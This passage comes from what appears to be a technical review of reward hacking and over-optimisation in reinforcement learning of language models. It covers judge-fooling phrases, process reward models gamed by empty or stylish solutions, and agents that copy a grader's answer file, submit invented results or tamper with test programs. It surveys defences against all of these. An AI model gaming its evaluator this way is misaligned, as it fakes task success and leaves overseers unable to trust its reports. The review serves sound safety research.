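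A larger reward model is also less reliable protection than the original experiment suggests. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6B to 20B parameters on pairs containing a sound answer and one altered to exploit a typical weakness. The models ranked the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and the 20B model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration. Gao and colleagues varied size within one family of models trained on the same data, whereas these eight also differ in many other ways.

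Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$ and the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain is at most

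$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term comes from counting the labelled responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those $2M$. The highest of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so with $p=1$ for simplicity, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $4.2\sigma$ and 300,000 allow at most $5.2\sigma$. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. Moving the policy beyond $K\approx\ln(1+2pM)$ can't raise this maximum further and risks over-optimisation.

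Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-a-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. They optimised by best-of-$n$ and by reweighting the original policy's responses, so the result may not carry over to PPO or GRPO. The formula describes the best achievable gain, which levels off, and doesn't predict how far the gain would fall if the optimisation were run badly.

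### Random errors and the strength of the signal

Evaluators that return only right or wrong call for a different analysis. Suppose their errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends on whether the response is correct and on nothing else about it. With the false positive rate $\rho^+$ and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ defined earlier, a wrong response earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. The difference is

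$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A perfect evaluator has $J=1$. Every response receives $\rho^+$ regardless of its quality, but subtracting a baseline during training removes this constant. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by $J$.

The error rates on MATH-500 given earlier lead to these values:

- Rule checker: $J=1-0-0.104\approx0.90$.
- Language-model verifier: $J=1-0.336-0.162\approx0.50$.

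GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the average advantage of right responses then exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q$ is the share of responses that earn a reward. The table applies this formula to the two evaluators, assuming large groups.

| Share of responses that are right | Perfect evaluator | Rule checker | Language-model verifier |
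|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |

On the harder questions, the language-model verifier keeps only 31% of the perfect evaluator's signal, even though its $J$ is still 0.50. Its many false positives increase the spread of the rewards, and GRPO divides by that spread.

Rad and colleagues then modelled how the probability $p$ of a wrong response changes during training with learning rate $\eta$:

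$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong responses die out if $J>0$ and take over if $J<0$. At $J=0$ the policy only drifts. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with various amounts of injected error, and accuracy did rise when $J$ was positive and fall when it was negative.

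#### Does noise affect final accuracy?

The prediction about final accuracy has held up less well. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in Rad and colleagues' own runs reached 20.8% with clean rewards. At $J=0.3$, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Longer training might have closed these gaps, but *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that extra computation did not close such gaps on GSM8K. It tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B and 1.5B and added computation as more rollouts per question.

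Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. The theory's main result leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$.

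Random errors therefore mostly slow learning, and they often cost a few points of final accuracy as well.

### Errors the policy can reproduce

The calculation of $J$ assumes that the policy can't influence the error rates. Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer containing a certain phrase, and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, $J$ is 0.99. If training spreads the phrase to every answer, the false positive rate rises to 1 and $J$ falls to 0.

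Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers. A program can check every answer to these sums exactly, and they built specific flaws into that program. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Flaw in the evaluator | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
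|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

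An evaluator that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm to Qwen, but one that accepted a single word ruined the policy. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% of the questions correctly at the sampling temperature used in training, so the result in the last row is much worse than with no training.

The two words did different damage because the policy picked up a different habit with each. With the polite word, it opened politely and then usually did the sum correctly. Soon nearly every rollout earned a reward, so rollouts in the same group tied and learning plateaued. With the programming word, the policy began to write a program and make up its output. Correct answers worked out in ordinary prose then earned no more than this made-up output, and accuracy collapsed.

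#### Frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a pattern's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would have if the evaluator were perfect. It is positive if those responses tend to be right. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, including these four.

| Conditional advantage | Share of responses containing the phrase before training (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
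|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1 | 68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1 | 72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9 | 89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8 | 2 |

Phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau whether or not they were common. A phrase associated with bad work was disastrous if it was common at the start, but if it was rare, the accurate part of the reward eliminated it before the flaw could make it more common.

An evaluator with a lower error rate at the start of training didn't guarantee a better policy. An evaluator that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both. But the policy trained with it ended up worse, apparently because training pushed the policy's answers steadily in one direction.

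The flaw was more harmful when it was more reliable. When the programming word earned a reward only half the time, the policy no longer exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect evaluator. This makes sense because a right answer always earned 1, while a wrong answer with the word earned only 0.5 on average, instead of the 1 it earned when the word always worked.

The starting policy also mattered. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the programming word during training, so it learned as if the flaw didn't exist. The main results also held for OLMo3-32B, but all these results come from one arithmetic task with flaws the researchers chose.

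Reproducible false negatives were much less harmful, since the policy could learn to avoid them without giving up correct answers. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. They note, however, that a policy can learn nothing about a subject if the evaluator rejects every answer on it.

#### Flaws that nobody planted

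A policy trained against an ordinary evaluator can collapse into repeating a stock phrase or giving empty responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept a stock opening with no answer after it, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became that opening. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

But some naturally occurring false positives have been harmless. MBPP's incomplete unit tests raised a policy's training reward by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, which suggests that no single strategy could reliably make a wrong program pass the tests.

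### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

Static tests can list an evaluator's flaws, but they don't show which ones a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple measure called *exposure*. If a training step has $N$ responses, the policy produces a pattern with probability $\hat p$ and the judge accepts it with probability $\mathrm{FPR}$, then

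$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

is the number of times per step that the pattern earns an undeserved reward at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

Suppose a step has 256 responses. The judge accepts pattern A 61% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time, but the policy produces A in 2% of responses and B in only 0.5%. The exposures are

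$$256\times0.02\times0.61\approx3.1\quad\text{and}\quad256\times0.005\times0.90\approx1.2,$$

so the policy should exploit A first, even though B is the more serious flaw in the judge.

#### How the test worked

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a language-model judge as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer, such as bare symbols, claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the grader, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind on 471 problems.

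The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. To get measurable rates, Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every level. They recorded the predicted exposures before training.

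A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test responses in which it fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Prediction based on | First exploited pattern named correctly |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's acceptance rate only | 6 of 12 |
| Policy's production rate only | 2 of 12 |

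No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs, and exploitation began sooner at higher exposures.

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure and one of its two factors ranked differently. Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs. In four other runs they blocked one pattern with a rule, and in three of them exposure correctly identified which remaining pattern the policy exploited first.

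#### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

All 12 cases arose on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None arose on questions it had solved five to seven times, even with exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO probably explains much of this, because it compares each response with others in its group. On hard questions, the exploitable judges accepted only 19% to 23% of early responses, so an accepted trick scored far above its group's average and got a large advantage. On easy questions, they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage for the same trick was about 2.6 times smaller. A pattern that a judge accepts 60% of the time would even become less common on those questions, because it scores below average. The hard and easy questions also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

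#### What exposure leaves out

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict later changes. In four of the six runs with two planted patterns, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training. Once most responses in a group use the same pattern, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can earn a positive advantage.

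The study also shows why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it. One verifier judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, but all three starting policies learned to exploit it on the hard questions. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate, yet just one of the three policies learned to exploit that model. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty answers far more often than the original model did.

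The main weakness is that the patterns were planted. Without planting, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every pattern, and three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The 12 cases also started from only three versions of a single 1.5B policy. The result is good evidence about which known flaw comes to dominate once a policy already produces several, but much weaker evidence about how often exploitation starts by itself or about flaws that nobody thought to look for.

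### Process rewards for surface form

A process reward model was very easy to fool in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), even though it grades every step rather than only the final answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, using only the process reward model's score as the reward.

| Process reward model | Reward at the start | Highest reward | Highest accuracy |
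|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | about 0.1 | over 0.8 | 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | not reported | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

The Qwen reward model checks each step of a solution for errors and scores the solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistakes, so it got full marks.

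The Skywork model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and the policy learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions for it. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems from AIME 2025, the average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained one's solutions after rewording. Rewording therefore removed

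$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx43\%$$

of the gain. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. It may come from content that looks mathematical and survives rewording.

Rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores that the Qwen model and a larger Skywork model gave them. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that these models ignore style. The policy apparently found wordings that the test set didn't contain.

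This was a harsh test, because AIME problems are far too hard for a 1.5B policy. The policy could hardly ever earn reward by answering correctly, so it could improve its score only by exploiting the evaluator. But collapse has also occurred on easy problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a process reward model graded whole solutions and a 1.5B policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

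Process rewards for search usually supplement an outcome reward, as in ProRAG. Exploitation could explain why ProRAG's process reward stopped helping at high weights, but so could reward errors that the policy can't exploit.

### Judges of long answers

A search agent that writes reports needs an evaluator for text with no single correct wording. Gupta and Joshi describe several training studies of such evaluators, none of which involved search.

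In one experiment, a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics. The judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later, so an increasing share of the apparent progress was false. A strong judge's errors showed no such trend. Even so, other judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had presumably learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out.

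Another study compared judges that reason before grading with judges that don't. At every model size, policies exploited the judges that don't reason. Training with the reasoning judges produced writing that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger "gold" judge used to measure true quality, and this writing won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A rising score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that the writing has improved.

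The time before exploitation starts can vary widely. When researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Exploitation began later when the biased feature had less to do with the task.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update may be an example outside the laboratory. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning raises whichever part of the reward is easiest to raise, and that in this case it was the part based on users' ratings.

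### Exploitation by search agents

A search agent has more ways to exploit an evaluator than a model that answers from memory. The agent chooses which evidence the evaluator receives, and some agents can also run programs or change files. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and concluded that nobody had yet studied how verifier errors affect the training of agents.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the closest evidence on finished agents. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing service logs, in a sandbox that contained shortcuts. One agent found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. Another read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

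The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but had much less reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The agents had no access to outside search, and all 13 models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

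Experiments in which a policy can overwrite its own evaluator are closer to agent training. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which two of eight models learned to tamper with the test program during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of these six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

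For search itself, the evidence is indirect. If the designer wants answers based on evidence, some of the rewards that search agents earned on training questions without evidence were probably false positives. WebGPT's use of an unreliable source is a single example and doesn't show that training made such use more common.

Exposure gives some reason to expect exploitation when agents write cited reports. Empty answers were so rare that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them, but agents already produce citations that don't support their claims. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports rely on such a citation and the judge accepts half of those. A step with 256 reports would then give $256\times0.05\times0.5=6.4$ undeserved rewards, well above the 1.92 at which exploitation began in the mathematics runs. Unsupported citations would become more common only if the judge accepted these reports more often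 than the agent's other reports on the same questions. That is most likely on hard questions, where the agent seldom finds real support.

No study covered here has tested this. A test would require training a search agent against a judge while a separate checker, hidden from the agent, opens the cited pages and records whether they support the claims.

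## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Over-optimisation requires a flaw in the evaluator, a policy that sometimes triggers it, and enough training for that behaviour to become common. Some remedies limit how far training goes, while others improve the evaluator or restrict when its scores are used. Most have been tested against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during actual reinforcement learning.

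### Limiting how far the policy moves

As in the earlier sycophancy example, training to convergence with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a habit by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the extra reward for the habit.

Suppose an agent that writes cited reports has two habits that each add 0.5 to its reward. It checks dates against a second source in 20% of its reports, which is useful, and it cites impressive but irrelevant pages in 0.1% of them, which is an exploit.

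| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Useful habit, starting at 20% | Exploit, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

A penalty weight of 0.1 works fairly well here, but only because the exploit started rare. The same penalty would let a useful habit that started at 0.1% reach only 13%, and an exploit that started at 20% reach 97%. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. Search-R1's weight of 0.001 would give almost no protection if training ran to convergence.

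Early stopping ends training before the true reward has fallen far. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their over-optimisation curves, the true reward depends only on the policy's distance from its starting point. If that holds, stopping at a given distance gives the same true reward as using a penalty to hold the policy there, so both methods can reach the curve's maximum but not increase it.

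The proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward. Stopping after a fixed number of steps is no substitute, because in studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the two rewards diverged after about 250 steps with a logic checker and about 450 with a fine-tuned judge.

The KL divergence by itself is also a poor indicator of over-optimisation. *RLAC* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B to write biographies, scored by the share of their claims that Wikipedia supports. The divergence rose with both the paper's own method and a fixed reward model, but the score went from 0.653 to 0.889 with the paper's method and reached only 0.723 with the fixed model.

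The penalty can also hinder learning. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that when every rollout in a GRPO group fails, the reward gives no signal but the penalty still pulls the policy back, so the policy can lose progress on hard questions. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the penalty to let the policy explore more.

### Averaging several evaluators

Suppose each of $k$ reward models makes errors of the same size, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. Averaging their scores divides the variance of the error by

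$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Averaging the scores of nine reward models cuts the error variance to a ninth if their errors are independent. This reduces errors specific to one model. But if all nine learned from similar data that long answers are better, the average still favours long answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth

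$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18$$

independent votes. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could exceed $1/0.391\approx2.6$.

All nine judges on the panel were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to do so less than once. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

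Some of these shared errors may be reasonable interpretations, because Kohli deliberately included questions that people disagree on. But the result was similar on pairs of responses from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

Requiring every judge to accept an answer is stricter than averaging their scores. If three independent judges each accept 20% of wrong answers, all three will accept only 0.8% of them. But if each also rejects 10% of right answers, the group will reject 27%. An answer containing a phrase that fools all three judges will also still earn full reward.

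Kohli tested evaluation rather than training. In RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Gupta and Joshi's method for combining judges accounts for the errors the judges share. It neutralised two stock phrases known to fool judges, but nobody has tested it in reinforcement learning.

### Using checkable rewards first

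A rule that compares answers does not reward length or confident wording. DeepSeek-R1, which popularised RLVR, learned from such rules. Gupta and Joshi say the rules were chosen because they resist exploitation. They consider the choice sound because false positives do more harm than false negatives when the overall learning signal is equally strong.

Rule-based rewards are safe only if they check for the intended behaviour. In one logic benchmark, the model had to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave the correct labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker, which required an answer to hold across logically equivalent versions of the task, kept the training reward close to the true reward.

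#### Consulting a model on rejected answers

A hybrid evaluator accepts every answer that a rule accepts and sends the rest to a language model to recover correct answers that the rule rejected. TinyV, a hybrid with a 1.5B-parameter verifier, improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points over the rule alone and made each training step only 6% slower. Another hybrid gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

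Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. This matters because the model checks every answer the rule rejects, including nearly all the wrong ones. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, the hybrid's false-positive rate equals the model's. The table combines error rates given earlier, assuming that the model wrongly rejects the same share of right answers among those it receives as it does in general. $J$ is the strength of the learning signal under random errors.

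| Evaluator | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| Rule, then the language-model verifier tested on MATH-500 | 33.6 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| Rule, then a model as strict as AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.94 |

The lenient verifier makes the hybrid worse than the rule alone, even though the verifier accepts most of the right answers that the rule rejects. With that verifier's false-negative rate, the hybrid would beat the rule only if the verifier accepted fewer than about 8.7% of wrong answers. The hybrid works better with the verifier that rejects many right answers, because the rule has already accepted most of them.

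A hybrid reward that sends answers failing the rule-based check to a model is as exploitable as that model. A wrong answer still earns the reward if it contains a phrase that makes the model accept it.

A verifier's higher accuracy in a static test may bring little benefit in training. xVerify is far more accurate than math-verify at classifying answers, but it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The improvement could be larger for retrieval questions, where rule-based verifiers probably reject more correct answers.

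### Restricting process rewards

The process reward models in the previous section did the most damage when they supplied the whole reward. VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, uses a process reward model to score steps only when every rollout in a group is wrong and the answer checker therefore provides no training signal. If some rollouts are right and others wrong, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all are right, the reward produces no update.

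Each step's credit is then the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, their credits are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. VeriGate normalises each credit by subtracting the average over all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation.

All-wrong groups are common. At the start of training, they made up 45.6% of groups on the MATH dataset for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and 82.9% on a harder dataset. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model. They also report less exploitation than when the process reward model graded whole solutions.

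They also prove that shifting or rescaling all credits in a group equally changes nothing, and present this as protection against exploitation. The protection is limited because a trick that only some rollouts use still raises their credits above the average, which is how training discovers tricks. Longer solutions can also collect more credit. If every step scores 0.5, the first step gets a credit of 3 in a six-step solution but only 1 in a two-step solution.

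The main protection against over-optimisation comes from using the process reward model only on hopeless questions. If the policy learned to write one empty sentence on these questions and the habit spread to easier ones, the answer checker would penalise it there. But nothing corrects the process reward model on the hopeless questions themselves, where exploitation tends to start. Agrawal and colleagues found that the model's scores matched correctness worst on the hardest problems.

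Restricting step rewards this way may remove much of their benefit for search agents. Huang and colleagues gave credit for evidence coverage, but it lost most of its benefit when they applied it only where the final answers tied. However, a program computed that credit, so it needed less restriction than a learned score would.

### Training the evaluator alongside the policy

A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change. Training the evaluator alongside the policy can keep it up to date, but the evaluator then needs its own source of ground truth.

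#### A verifier that learns from stored answers

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a 7B generator, which solves maths problems, and a 7B verifier, which writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. It updates the generator three times for every update to the verifier.

The verifier receives a reward when its verdict agrees with a check against the stored answer, and a smaller reward for correct formatting. The generator receives a reward for a correct answer, and each of its $K$ steps adds $1/K$ if the verifier marks it correct or subtracts $1/K$ if not. With GRPO, the weight on these step rewards starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001, so that the generator can get less reward from exploiting the verifier later in training.

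Early in training, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. Weighting right and wrong solutions by the inverse square root of their frequency remedied this. If 10% of solutions are right, each counts three times as much as a wrong one.

The new method averaged 46.1% accuracy on five competition benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer check alone, though it also used extra computation for a second model. In a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of a list of words, the generator did worse with a frozen verifier than with none, because the verifier's early step judgements were misleading.

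#### A critic that names one likely error

The method in *RLAC* suits long texts, where checking every claim takes a lot of work. For each biography the generator writes, a critic picks one claim that it predicts is wrong, and an outside validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is wrong, the generator gets 1 if it is right, and the other model gets 0. Both then train on preference pairs built from these results.

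This critic directs the validator to the weakest point, rather than helping the writer revise as the feedback critics described earlier do. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training reward | Share of claims supported | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every claim | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Validator checks the critic's choice | 0.889 | 76,800 |

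Two tests with Qwen3-4B show how much the method depends on the validator and on training the critic. When random labels replaced the validator's decisions, the score fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. With a fixed critic, the score was 0.825, higher than the 0.817 with a trained critic, but the generator achieved this partly by writing less. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

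The fixed critic also became less useful. In a programming version of the task, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

#### A critic that looks for the expert's answer

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2026) train a policy from expert answers without an answer checker. A critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer.

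Without the tie option, the critic could only guess when the two answers are equally good, and the policy's reward would become noise. In one of the better settings, the critic receives a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should pick an answer only if its confidence is above 55%. The same model serves as both policy and critic, and the critic also trains on old answers so that it can still detect weaknesses the policy used to have.

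| Task and model | Best method without a verifier (%) | Expert-or-policy critic (%) | Answer checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 24 with four numbers, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| General mathematics, 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The critic provides much of the benefit of an answer checker, but accuracy on general mathematics is still nine to ten points lower. On the 1.5B model, removing the old answers reduced this accuracy to 35.4%, and removing ties reduced it to 38.6%. The 7B policy's poems beat the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative. GPT-5 judged the poems, so that result depends on another evaluator's preferences.

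#### How the two can drift together

Lu and colleagues go furthest in merging the policy and the reward model. Their single model answers open-ended questions, scores its own answers and trains on those scores, while also learning to reproduce human preference rankings and solve problems with known answers. Without the human rankings, it scored 62.39 on RewardBench, close to the untrained model's 57.22, so learning to solve problems did not by itself make it a good judge. With both rankings and known answers, it scored 85.15.

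| Method | What anchors the evaluator | What the anchor leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | stored answers | the marks for individual steps |
| *RLAC* | an outside validator | omissions, and errors the critic never names |
| Cai and colleagues | expert answers | whether the critic recognises quality or only style |
| Lu and colleagues | human rankings and known answers | the model's scores for its own open-ended answers |

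Drift would start in the last column of the table. A maths verifier could solve each problem itself and give the right verdict but mark the steps unreliably, and the generator would still train on those marks. This didn't happen in the last-letters task, where correct step labels show that the verifier's step judgements improved during training. An expert-or-policy critic could identify expert answers by their phrasing, which would teach the policy to copy that phrasing while still getting the facts wrong.

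Training can drift far without an anchor such as correct labels. Gupta and Joshi describe methods that treat the policy's own most common answer as correct. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

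### Consulting a trusted measure

Egashira and colleagues used their arithmetic task, with the flaws described in the previous section, to test how often an oracle, an evaluator that makes no mistakes, has to replace a flawed one. Using the oracle once every 10 steps restored most of the progress when the flaw had only stalled learning, but only slowed the decline when the flaw had caused collapse. Preventing collapse required using the oracle every second step.

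Training ran for up to 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step, so the oracle would score about 12,800 rollouts in the first case and 64,000 in the second. That is feasible when the oracle is a program, but not when it is people checking research reports.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the flawed evaluator accepted nearly every wrong answer. This did no harm as long as the oracle returned often enough. Once every response contains the trigger, the flawed evaluator gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns only from the steps where the oracle gives the reward. A policy trained this way may look sound but still use the trigger.

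Monitoring takes far fewer checks than supplying the reward. If 5% of rewarded rollouts contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 will include at least one with probability $1-0.95^{60}\approx95\%$. The sample must come from the current policy, because an evaluator's error rate changes with the responses it scores. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and plotting a trusted reward beside the training reward.

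One clean audit is not enough, because exploits can reappear later in training. Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy can alter its evaluator, early attempts to do so may fail, become rarer, and then return and succeed. Automated auditors help in some cases. In a study of rubric rewards, one agent flagged all six exploited runs. But when a language model looked for exploits in sets of ten programming rollouts, it scored between 0 and 0.4 out of 1 on the subtler kinds.

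The trusted measure must also stay out of the reward, or the policy will start to optimise it too. It should be a different kind of check from the training evaluator, since a stronger judge can miss the same errors as a weaker one. Comparing a report's claims with the pages it cites is a better check than asking a larger model for another overall grade.

### Does patching only create a new target?

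Sceptics argue that patching a reward works only until the policy becomes strong enough to exploit the patched version. An exploit is a correct solution to the problem as the reward defines it. Adding a judge, a monitor or a list of forbidden tricks produces a different reward, which still differs from what the designers want. Better policies search more thoroughly for exploits, and agents with more tools have more places to find them. Training can also score the policy's outputs as many times as needed, while the evaluator relies on a limited supply of human judgements about what counts as cheating.

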